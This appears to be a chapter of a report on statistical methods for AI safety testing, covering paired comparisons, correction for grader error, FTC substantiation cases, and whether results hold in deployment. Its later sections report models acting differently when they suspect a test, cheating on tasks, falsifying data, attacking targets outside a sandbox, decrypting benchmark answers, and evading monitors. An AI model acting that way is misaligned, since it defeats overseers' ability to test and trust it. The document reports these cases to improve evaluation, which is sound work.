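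### Comparing two models

Developers often claim that a new model is safer than the one before. If both models answered the same prompts, the developer should use a paired test, which compares them prompt by prompt. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, explains the advantage with an analogy to exams. If one student scores 50% this year and another scored 60% last year, last year's questions may have been easier. The same gap is stronger evidence when both students sat the same exam.

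Suppose Model M failed on 5 of 500 prompts and its predecessor failed on 12 of the same 500. An ordinary comparison of the two totals gives a p-value of about 0.09, which means that if the models were equally safe, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 9% of the time. Most researchers would consider that inconclusive. McNemar's test, a standard paired test, uses only the prompts on which one model failed and the other didn't, and checks whether one model failed on more of them than chance would explain.

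If Model M's five failures were all on prompts that the old model also failed, the models differed on seven prompts and Model M did better on all of them. The p-value is then 0.016, which is fairly strong evidence of an improvement. But if the two models failed on entirely different prompts, they differed on 17 prompts and Model M did better on 12. The p-value is then 0.14. A reader can't tell these cases apart from the totals, which are the same in both. The developer also has to allow for its repeated wordings, since all seven prompts in the first case could be versions of one request.

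Testers can't pair results when the models answered different prompts or when a rival has published only its totals, so they need much larger samples. Kaur calculates that a tester would need about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. A test large enough to show that a model's failure rate is under 1% may therefore be far too small to show that the model is safer than a competitor's.

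Some of the difference between two models comes from chance, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) sampled 20 answers per prompt from one Llama model and found that a single answer disagreed with the majority about 7.5% of the time. Averaging several answers to each prompt reduces this noise. Wang calculates the effect for HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions. If only overall scores are compared, two models that each get about half the questions right must differ by about 11 percentage points before the gap is statistically significant. Comparing them question by question lowers that to 8 points, and also averaging several answers to each question lowers it to between 2 and 4. More answers to the same prompts cannot make up for a poor choice of prompts, because they give no information about the requests the developer left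 out.

Comparing several models adds another source of error. Six models make 15 pairs, and if each comparison has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 54%. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) therefore recommends pairing results question by question and correcting for the number of comparisons.

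### Publishing the best of several results

FTC staff advise companies to report every result, because the best of several results may be due to luck. Suppose Model M's true refusal rate on harmful requests is 98%. On a single set of 500 independent prompts, it has about a 6.5% chance of scoring 99% or better. If the developer tries ten such sets, the chance that at least one reaches 99% rises to about 49%.

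The same thing happens when a developer tests many versions of a model and releases the one with the best score. That version is probably good, but it has probably been lucky too, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated the size of this effect on public leaderboards, which rank models by benchmark score. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software tasks taken by 173 models, the leading score of 79.2% was an estimated 0.9 points or so too high, more than the typical gain when a new model took the lead in 2025. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated excess ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

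The correction by Xu and colleagues repeatedly draws random subsets of the tasks, ranks the models again on each, and measures how far the winner's score on the subset exceeds its score on the full test. Their mathematics relies on the tasks being independent draws from one population, and on the models falling into groups of exactly equal ability with clear gaps between them. They acknowledge that the second assumption is an idealization. They checked the method by picking winners on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescoring them on the other half, and the correction reduced the average error from 2.38 points to 0.73.

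A developer can avoid most of the bias without any correction by using one set of prompts to choose which version to release and a new set to measure that version's refusal rate. Keeping the prompts secret is not enough, because the bias comes from selecting a lucky result and would arise even if no model had ever seen the prompts.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A model that answers a billion requests a day could fail thousands of times a day and still have a failure rate too low for any affordable test to detect. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate rare failures from smaller samples. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each test request's probability of drawing a harmful answer, then study how the highest of these probabilities grow as the number of requests increases.

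Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, one in 100 has at least a 0.01% chance of drawing a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 0.1% chance. The method assumes that the natural logarithm of the highest chance shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in requests. Here it goes from −9.2 to −6.9, three-quarters of its previous size. At the same rate, it would be −5.2 for the riskiest request in 10,000 and −3.9 for the riskiest in 100,000. The developer would then forecast that the riskiest of 100,000 requests would draw a harmful answer about 2% of the time, although no request in the test was that risky.

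Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to warn a developer of a problem but too rough to support a precise rate in a system card. Most of the experiments measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence, because that takes much less computation than judging every possible harmful answer.

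Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to a small Llama model. Its single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of them, but when they sampled 10,000 answers per request, at least one was harmful for 74%. To estimate each request's risk with fewer samples, they alter the model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often, sample from the altered model, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it compared with the altered one. A harmful answer that is 1,000 times as likely from the altered model counts as a thousandth of a failure. The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

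This technique, called importance sampling, can go badly wrong if the altered model seldom produces a kind of failure that the original produces. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that the few examples that turn up then receive enormous weights, and the estimate can collapse. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and keep shifting effort toward partly written answers that seem likely to end in a failure.

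Angell and colleagues' method requires access to the model's weights, which most outside testers lack. It also depends on an automated grader, whose mistakes could outnumber the real failures when the failure rate is one in 10,000. They tested the method only on single requests to models that do not reason before answering.

The forecasts of Jones and colleagues rest on a more basic assumption, that the test requests come from the same population as the requests the model will receive after release. If Model M's developer applied the method to the 50 requests its staff invented, it would forecast the model's responses to millions more requests of the same kind. The forecast would not cover attackers who change their methods in response to the safeguards.

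## Checking how the answers were graded

Another AI model marked 99% of Model M's 500 answers as refusals. The confidence interval around that figure accounts for chance in the choice of prompts, but not for grading errors. If the grader correctly flagged five failures but missed five more, Model M failed 2% of the time, not 1%. Running more prompts through the same grader would repeat the error.

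### How a model grader works

A tester gives the grader a request, the model's answer and usually a rubric (a set of written rules for deciding which answers are unsafe). The grader returns either a label or a score that the tester converts into a label. Some graders are general-purpose models that take the rubric as an instruction. Others, such as Llama Guard, have had extra training for the task.

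In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe the more elaborate grader used for FAR.AI's ranking of models. For each harmful request, they listed the information that a harmful answer would contain. A model then scores each answer from 0 to 1 on compliance, relevance to the attacker's goal, and how much of the listed information it includes. An answer counts as a successful jailbreak only if it scores at least 0.75 for compliance, 0.75 for relevance and 0.5 for the listed information.

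### Refusals, tone and partial help

Simpler graders can mark an answer as safe just because it contains a refusal. Timm and colleagues warned their human labelers about answers that open with an apology and then supply the instructions anyway. Graders can also flag safe answers as unsafe. In *SARSteer* (2025), which tested a defense for models that process audio, people labeled 500 answers and found 43 that the grader had wrongly flagged. All 43 began with a clear refusal and went on to harmless related material, such as why the request was dangerous.

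Graders can also judge an answer by its tone instead of its content. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite answers as stories without changing how harmful they were. A person gave the stories the same labels as the originals, but one grader missed 36% of the unsafe stories, up from 12% of the unsafe originals. A grader can make the opposite error when an answer sounds menacing but contains nothing an attacker could use.

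Partial or disguised help is especially hard to grade. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight AI graders sort the same 900 answers into refusal, evasion, compliance and gibberish. The share marked as compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%, depending on the grader. Three small graders tended to mark harmful answers as evasion when the answers were written as fiction or history lessons.

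On a second set of 900 answers, one of these graders never marked an answer as compliant, although the AI model that Bin Safi used as a reference had done so 128 times. The two still agreed on 78% of the answers, mostly because so many were obvious refusals. Overall agreement is a poor measure of a safety grader, because a grader that passes every answer will be right 99% of the time if the model being tested fails 1% of the time.

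### Correcting the failure rate

Two other figures are more informative. Sensitivity is the share of unsafe answers that the grader catches, and specificity is the share of safe answers that it passes. The observed failure rate combines the unsafe answers it caught with the safe answers it wrongly flagged:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

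true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists have long used this formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI graders. The table shows what Model M's observed failure rate of 1% would imply with different graders.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected failure rate |
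|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 100% | 2.0% |
| 80% | 99.5% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 99% | 0% |
| 80% | 98% | Below zero |

A result below zero means that the grader flagged fewer answers than expected from false alarms alone. Either this happened by chance or the error rates are wrong for this test, so the developer cannot treat the result as proof that the model never fails.

Small errors in specificity matter so much because nearly all the answers are safe. With a corrected rate of 0.6%, about three of the 500 answers are unsafe and the other 497 are safe. Lowering specificity by half a percentage point would therefore add two or three flags, while cutting sensitivity from 80% to 40% would remove only about one.

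The Bristol Vaccine Centre gives a medical example in which 10% of people have a disease and a test catches 80% of the cases. Missed cases and false alarms cancel out only if the test's specificity, the share of people without the disease who test negative, is about 97.8%. If 1% of people had the disease, the specificity would have to be about 99.8% for the errors to cancel out. With 1% affected and a specificity of 97.8%, about 73% of positive results would be false alarms.

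False alarms accumulate over repeated tries, just as real jailbreaks do. If an attacker tries 500 times and gets only safe answers, a grader that wrongly flags 0.5% of safe answers still has a 92% chance of flagging at least one. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined an attack that tries up to 10,000 variations of each request. In one comparison, the attack had the highest success rate of those tested, but the lowest once the researchers adjusted for false alarms.

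### Graders compared with people

Three of these studies give enough detail to calculate both kinds of error.

| Study | Answers labeled by people | Overall agreement | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiras and colleagues (four graders) | 100 | 70% to 93% | 50% to 98% | 78% to 90% |
| *SARSteer* | 500 | 91% | 98% | 86% |
| Timm and colleagues | 600 | 89% | 76% | 98% |

The graders in *SARSteer* and *AI Security Leaderboard* agreed with people about equally often, but one raised many false alarms while the other missed almost a quarter of the jailbreaks.

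Model M's developer could not assume that any of these error rates applied to its own grader. Even the grader with the best specificity would wrongly flag about 11 of 500 safe answers, while Model M's grader flagged only five answers in total. Model M's answers are probably easier to grade, since most are plain refusals of plain requests, but the developer cannot know this without checking.

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, which collected 6,642 human labels, reports the most pessimistic results. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four safety graders did little better than guessing. However, the labels covered only answers that another grader had already flagged as harmful, which left out most of the easy refusals, so the results apply more to difficult answers than to a whole test. On some kinds of request, the graders were nearly unanimous and usually wrong, so a developer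 cannot replace human checking with more graders.

### When people disagree

The correction treats human labels as the truth, which Lee and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification, since people can disagree about the same answer. In *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic models, two annotators agreed on 85.8% of 1,440 answers when choosing between two labels, but on 78.1% when choosing among three. In *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), three people reviewed 76 answers that a grader had called unsafe. One confirmed 71 and another confirmed 61.

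Disagreements of this size can be larger than a low failure rate itself. Timm and colleagues included 100 randomly chosen jailbreak attempts on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in their sample. The automated grader counted two successes, and the human labelers counted five others. When reviewers reread the disputed answers without seeing the earlier labels, they decided that none of the seven was a success. The measured success rate was 2%, 5% or 0%, depending on who graded the answers.

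Across the whole sample, this second reading reversed 18 of 84 disputed human labels and raised agreement from 86% to 89%. It could not have lowered agreement, because the reviewers reread only the answers on which the person and the grader had disagreed. A fairer check would also include some answers on which they had agreed.

Some grading disagreements are about the rules for labeling answers. A model asked how to steal card data might explain how to protect it instead. Bin Safi first counted such answers as refusals and then reclassified them as evasions. This and two other decisions made after the first round of labeling reduced the refusal rate from about 58% to 41%, although the share of answers marked as compliance hardly changed. A developer that advertises a refusal rate therefore needs to decide how to count evasive and mixed answers before it sees the results.

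A grader may not follow the rubric it is given. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that graders largely kept to their own boundary between safe and unsafe even when researchers told them to apply a different policy. For example, a hospital might want its pharmacists to get detailed answers about toxic doses, but a grader could mark those answers as unsafe even if the rubric allowed them.

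### Regrading Model M's test

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) recommends checking automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample, which is good advice for safeguard tests too.

Model M's test has only 500 answers, so people can check all of them. At two minutes per answer, one person would need about 17 hours. Ideally, two people would check the answers independently, and a third would settle their disagreements. They should also work blind, like the experts in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate phones. Those experts could not see which model had produced an output, how the automated grader had scored it, or what the other expert thought.

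In a test with 50,000 answers, people could read every answer the grader flagged, which would remove the false alarms. The missed failures are harder to find. Suppose the grader flagged 500 answers and people confirmed that 250 were unsafe, or 0.5% of all the answers. If they also read 300 randomly chosen answers from the ones it passed and found nothing unsafe, then by the rule of three, up to 1% of the passed answers could still be unsafe. The overall failure rate could then be as high as 1.5%.

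A developer that uses the correction formula instead has to label enough safe and unsafe answers to estimate both error rates. The standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

√[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × c(1 − c)/a + t² × s(1 − s)/b] / (s + c − 1)

where p is the observed failure rate on n prompts, t is the corrected rate, s is the sensitivity and c is the specificity. People labeled a safe answers and b unsafe ones.

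Suppose Model M's grader wrongly flagged one of 200 safe answers and caught 40 of 50 unsafe ones, which gives the 99.5% specificity and 80% sensitivity in the earlier example. Lee and colleagues' 95% interval, which corrects for grading errors and adjusts for small samples, runs from 0 to about 2.6%, compared with 0.4% to 2.3% when grading errors are ignored. The correction lowers the estimated failure rate to 0.6% but raises the upper limit, so the developer's claim is slightly weaker. Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate, which is based on a single false alarm.

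Finding 50 unsafe answers would also be difficult, because Model M's test probably produced only a handful. The developer could take them from an older model that fails more often, but graders do not make the same mistakes on every model's answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that borrowing error rates from another model can make the worse of two models look better. The labeled sample should therefore come from the test that the claim is based on. If the developer labels extra flagged answers, it must weight them down to their true proportion, or it will overestimate the false alarms and underestimate the misses.

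Whichever method it uses, the developer should publish the grader's error rates and how often its human readers disagreed. Bin Safi also recommends giving the exact version of the grader, the full rubric and the number of answers under each label. The developer could then state in Model M's card that two blinded readers found eight of the 500 answers unsafe, that a third reader settled six others they had disagreed about, and that the rubric is in the appendix.

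### When the graders have to be experts

Any careful reader can recognize a plain refusal, so most of the answers behind Model M's 99% can be graded without an expert. An expert is needed when the harm depends on facts or judgment that ordinary readers lack, as with the claim that Model M "resists misuse for weapons." Timm and colleagues' labelers were experienced red-teamers, not weapons specialists. They judged whether an answer was specific enough for an expert to assess, but not whether it was correct, so their labels can support a claim that a model gave detailed instructions, but not that the instructions would work.

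Clinicians need to grade the answers behind the self-harm claim, because a reply that seems kind to an ordinary reader could be dangerous for a particular patient. For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers about serious mental health situations. They agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. With that much disagreement, grades from a single clinician per answer could not support a figure as exact as 99%.

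## Showing that test results hold for the product in use

Even if people reread all 500 of Model M's answers and confirmed the 495 refusals, the result would describe only one version of the model answering single typed requests. The hospital needs to know how the product will behave with its patients. In two FTC cases, a company relied on a genuine test result but advertised more than the test had measured.

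### Firestone's ten runs

From January 1967 to September 1968, Firestone advertised in national magazines that its Wide Oval tire would "stop 25% quicker." Its only evidence was a comparison with another Firestone tire of standard width, in ten runs on one day in May 1966. Firestone made every run on the same wet, smooth concrete at 15 miles an hour, with the same load and tire pressure. The wide tire stopped in 53.2 feet on average and the standard tire in 75.8, a difference of 29.8%.

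The wide tire's longest stop was 55 feet and the standard tire's shortest was 70, a gap too large for chance to explain. The FTC did not dispute the measurements, but it objected that Firestone had used one set of tests on one surface to claim an advantage on all roads, in all weather, over all regular tires. Drivers had neither the equipment nor the knowledge to check a claim that affected their safety, so the FTC considered it unfair and deceptive to make the claim without substantial test data.

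Firestone replied that its result could be extrapolated to other conditions. The FTC's own expert, Dr. Brenner, seemed to concede that a tire that stopped quicker on a wet surface would do better still on a dry one. But he would not accept that any single surface could represent driving conditions nationwide. His own traction tests had used five surfaces, about 65 sets of tires and two maneuvers. The Sixth Circuit upheld the FTC's finding and was tempted to object to the single test speed as well. The judges were "by no means sure" that the claim was false, but they had to decide only whether Firestone had enough evidence for it.

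### Workado's 98%

Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* (2025), students in Norway had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado applied the students' 98.3% accuracy result for academic text to the marketing copy its customers submitted and to text from other AI models, without testing the tool on either.

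The students had also published results for non-academic text, which were much worse. The FTC's announcement of the case gave the tool's accuracy on general content as 53%, and an official said it "did no better than a coin toss." According to the complaint, 53.2% was the share of AI-written non-academic text that the model caught, and its best overall accuracy on a mix of human and AI writing was 74.5%. The coin-toss comparison is fair for a marketer who wants to know whether AI-written copy will be caught, but a student worried about a false accusation would need to know the share of human writing that the tool wrongly flags.

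Neither figure is close to 98%. The FTC charged that the claim was false or misleading, or was unsubstantiated when Workado made it. Workado settled, so no court reviewed the FTC's reasoning. Workado's position was weaker than Firestone's because the source of its figure had already published poor results for the kind of text Workado's customers used, whereas nobody had shown that the Wide Oval did worse on other surfaces.

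### The model, its filters and further training

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor," it means that the model scored better on a set of tests someone built. There are several reasons such a score might not hold for the product on sale, and each needs to be addressed with its own evidence.

Developers often keep adjusting a model until shortly before release, so testers may receive an earlier snapshot, called a checkpoint. Apollo Research, an outside testing organization, spent three days examining a version that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls "near-final" and "representative." To show that a checkpoint is representative, the developer can rerun part of the test on the released version and compare the answers prompt by prompt.

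The product may also include filters that block dangerous requests or answers. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on GPT-6 Astra without the safeguards it uses in production. If those safeguards only block requests or answers, the tests would, if anything, overestimate how often a customer would get harmful help. Testing without them would also underestimate how often the product refuses harmless requests, because filters block some of those too.

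Filters that pass a blocked request to another model, as Claude Fable 5's do, also complicate testing. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered such requests in Anthropic's own apps, but the API refused them unless the tester had turned on a fallback. Hospital software that uses the API and the app on a patient's phone could therefore answer the same question differently under the same model name. Two product names can also refer to one underlying model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that this is true of those two products, and that Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards so that anyone can use it. The developer should run the test through the channel customers use, with the same filters and settings, and then repeat it without the filters to show how much of the protection depends on them.

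One of those settings is how long the model reasons before it answers. For an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings because those settings account for the vast majority of use. That choice suits a claim about typical users, but a customer who pays for the longest reasoning needs results from tests at that setting.

Fine-tuning changes the model, so if the hospital trains Model M further on its own notes, the developer's 99% was measured on a model the hospital no longer uses. The developer could fine-tune Model M on a few typical datasets and test each resulting version, which would support a claim about customers with similar data. But it cannot test every customer's version, so it should limit its claim to the unmodified model and give customers a way to rerun the test.

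### Conversations, languages and tools

Model M's test prompts were all single requests, but a patient might talk to the model for an hour. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 shows that results for the two can differ. On single requests, the model gave harmless responses slightly less often than Claude Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations, it did better than Claude Opus 5 on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations. A reader could not have predicted those changes from the average for single requests.

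To support a claim about conversations, the developer has to test conversations, ideally ones that develop in response to the model's answers. OpenAI does this for mental health and self-harm by having another system play a difficult user. It checks every reply and reports the share that complies with its policies. Readers can easily mistake this figure for the share of conversations that stay safe. If each reply has an independent 99% chance of being safe, a conversation with 40 replies has a 33% chance (1 − 0.99^40) of containing at least one unsafe reply. Replies in a real conversation are not independent, so the developer should count unsafe conversations directly.

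Results from an English test provide little evidence about how safe the model is for the hospital's Spanish-speaking patients. Translating the same requests and comparing the answers in pairs would isolate the effect of language, but translations miss slang and the way people switch between languages in one sentence, so native speakers need to write some of the prompts. People also need to recheck the grader in Spanish, since it may make different mistakes there. Each language needs its own sample. By the rule of three, supporting a claim of less than 1% failures in one language takes about 300 independent requests without a failure, so supporting it separately for ten languages takes about 3,000.

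The gap between test results and behavior in use is wider when a model works as an agent, using tools to send email, run code or spend money. A chat model does harm through what it writes, but an agent can also do harm through its actions, such as deleting a file before refusing the request in its final message. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without its production safeguards, the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model in the comparison, although its results on the standard safety tests were broadly similar to its predecessor's. Testers therefore have to give the agent realistic tools and grade its actions as well as its words.

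Test results also depend on the agent's instructions. OpenAI put four models in simulated workplace applications and counted bad outcomes such as unauthorized purchases and leaked data. GPT-5.6 Sol had a bad outcome in 18.8% of runs without instructions on when to stop and ask the user for approval, and in 8.0% with them. The rates for GPT-6 Astra were 3.4% and 3.0%. OpenAI includes those instructions by default, so 8.0% is the fairer figure for Sol as most users get it. A business that replaces the instructions with its own could see a rate closer to 18.8%.

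### Prompts the model has already seen

A model may do well on a test because the questions or answers were in its training data, a problem called contamination. For example, a model could learn to refuse the published prompts in a refusal test without learning to refuse similar ones.

A model that can search the web may also find the answers during the test. BrowseComp measures how well models find obscure information online, and some of its answers have leaked into academic papers, blog posts and code repositories. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes more unusual cases in which the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

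New questions are the best remedy for contamination. After GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into attacks, OpenAI worried that the test was contaminated and built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. OpenAI also wrote one of its agent safety tests after it had finished training Astra. In that test, a second model has just blocked one of the agent's actions, and the agent fails if it retries the action or looks for a way around the block. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 5% of runs, and Astra failed in none. For its fixed set of jailbreaks, OpenAI drew half the prompts from an attacking model it had not used to produce training data. Results on that half are better evidence of how Astra would handle unfamiliar attacks, though people who adapt their attacks to the model may still succeed more often.

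### Evaluation awareness

Even when a question is new, a model may recognize that it is being tested. This recognition is called evaluation awareness, and it may change how the model behaves. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. A model could develop a similar pattern without deliberate programming, because training that rewards good behavior in test-like situations could teach it to be more careful in those situations than elsewhere.

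Testers look for evaluation awareness by reading the model's written reasoning for remarks such as "this may be a test," or by using interpretability tools, which translate some of a model's internal activity into concepts people can understand. The table combines figures from OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra with Anthropic's figures as reported in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

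| Test | Model | Share of runs with awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated coding work, written reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| Apollo Research's tests, written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| | GPT-6 Astra, same reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| | GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 50.6% |
| Anthropic's behavioral audit, internal activity | Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
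| | Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| | Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

The three groups are not comparable. OpenAI and Apollo counted runs in which the model voiced awareness. Anthropic counted only those in which an AI judge connected the awareness to a concrete choice the model made. Within each group, though, the newest model has the highest rate. The trend has continued. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI's November card reported more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

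A low rate of misbehavior in testing may not support a safety claim. In one of Apollo's tests, GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about the model either way, because the model showed so much awareness of being tested and Apollo had so little time to test it.

A model's written reasoning is also an incomplete record. Mowshowitz describes GPT-6 Astra as highly aware of evaluations, "including silently," so a model that never mentions being tested may still have recognized the test.

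### How awareness changes behavior

A high rate of awareness does not by itself mean that a test makes the model look better than it is. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reported much more voiced awareness than in earlier models but only modest effects on behavior. According to cheema, the card for Mythos 5.2 gives little indication of whether awareness made the model act better or worse, or by how much. The criticism is reasonable, because a reader who knows only the 43% figure cannot tell whether to adjust the other results up or down.

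One outside experiment suggests that the effect can now be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single artificial task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

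Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found an effect in the opposite direction. They compared how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in tests and in similar situations in real use. All six models did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often guessed wrongly what the test was about. For example, an agent that thinks it is being graded on finishing the job might push past a warning it would otherwise respect.

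In a follow-up experiment, telling the agent only that it was being tested did not significantly change its results. Telling it the test's true purpose improved them substantially, and telling it a false purpose made them worse. This may partly explain why the two studies' results differ, because peralice's sentence also described what the benchmark measured.

A model can also be wrong about being in a test, so a developer cannot dismiss bad behavior in a test just because the model suspected it was being tested. The UK AI Security Institute put GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when the rules were more explicit. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, so perhaps it would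 hold back in a real one. But the institute pointed out that in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before attacking it.

### Estimating behavior in use

Model M's developer could start by separating the answers by whether the model showed awareness of being tested. Suppose it did on 200 of the 500 prompts, and all five failures were among the other 300. The failure rate without signs of awareness is then 1.7% (5 of 300), which is a better guide to real use than the overall 1%. If all five failures were among the 200, the test probably makes the model look worse than it is. With so few failures, either pattern could be chance, and the prompts the model recognized as tests may have been easier or harder than the rest. The developer can avoid this difference in difficulty by running every prompt twice, with and without a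 sentence describing what the test measures.

A better approach is to build tests from real use. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to its agent, Codex, and kept each conversation up to the last turn. It then had GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce a new ending, while another model simulated the tools. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehavior, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 of Astra's endings (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%).

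To check how realistic the simulation was, OpenAI also showed an AI judge a real ending and one of Astra's simulated endings. The judge picked the simulated one as real 42.6% of the time; 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. Leaving out every task on which either model voiced awareness changed Astra's advantage over Sol only slightly, from 53% fewer flags to 57% fewer, so voiced awareness does not explain why Astra did better. The 0.063% is less reliable as an estimate of behavior in the world, because OpenAI's employees give Codex different work than customers do, and OpenAI itself recommends using the results only as an additional signal.

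### Passing once and passing every time

Patients will ask Model M the same thing in many ways, so the hospital also needs to know how consistent its responses are. OpenAI scores one of its jailbreak tests for consistency, passing the model only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the attacker's attempts. The same rule would suit a refusal test, with a request counted as refused only if the model refuses every wording of it.

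Model M refused 99% of the prompts, but the share of the 50 requests that it refused in every wording was lower. That share is 90% (45 of 50) if its five failures fell on five different requests, and 98% (49 of 50) if all five were wordings of one request. The developer already has the data to calculate the share and could publish it without further testing.

### Monitoring after release

Real users will do things a test's designers did not think of, however realistic the test is. OpenAI automatically monitors all use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, checking the model's actions and reasoning for signs of misbehavior. It also continues to track the categories in its safety tests after launch.

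Monitoring can produce stronger evidence than the original test. Suppose people have a million conversations a week with Model M, and 1,000 of them contain a harmful request. If reviewers read a random 300 of those 1,000 and found that the model refused every request, the rule of three would support a failure rate below 1% on requests from real users. But the 1,000 are hard to find. An automated filter will tend to miss disguised requests, which are also the ones the model is most likely to fail to refuse. Reading conversations at random would avoid that bias, but reviewers would need to read about 300,000 to find 300 harmful requests.

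A lack of alarms is even weaker evidence. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when told to, and that it was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal misbehavior in its reasoning. To rely on a monitor, a developer has to know what share of failures the monitor misses, which the developer can estimate by planting known failures among the conversations. Some customers may not let the developer read their conversations. A hospital with confidential patient records, for example, might have to do its own monitoring and report failures to the developer.

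### When a changed model needs a new test

The Workado settlement suggests a standard for repeating an old claim. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) says the company's evidence must be sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness." The order binds only Workado, but a test of last spring's model is poor evidence for a different model that the developer now sells under the same name.

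How much the developer has to retest depends on what it changed. Further training can affect any behavior, so every claim in the card needs new results. Loosening a filter requires new jailbreak tests, and tightening one requires a new count of refused harmless requests. Giving the model tools requires agent tests, even if the model is the same. A retest can also be necessary when the developer has changed nothing, for instance after someone publishes a working jailbreak.

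Developers already do some of this. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company rechecks new models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. When it updated two smaller models in October 2026, it published new results for them in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), including results on jailbreaks, mental health and agents' behavior. Retesting can also reveal that safeguards have weakened. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI found GPT-6.2 had become less resistant to jailbreaks in some respects, and that it adjusted what the two new models refuse.

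A quick retest will catch only large changes. With a one-sided test at the usual 5% level, a developer needs about 1,800 independent prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of noticing that the failure rate has doubled from 1% to 2%. A retest with Model M's 500 prompts would often miss this change. Using the same prompts for both versions helps, as long as the developer has not trained the new version on them.

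Comparisons between model versions need particular care, because the test may have changed too. OpenAI warns that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable, since its policies, graders and prompts change over time. A developer should therefore run both versions through the current test before claiming that Model M 1.1 is safer than 1.0. Until then, it can still report that version 1.0 refused 495 of 500 prompts, as long as it also says that customers now get version 1.1.

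## Keeping the test record and using outside testers

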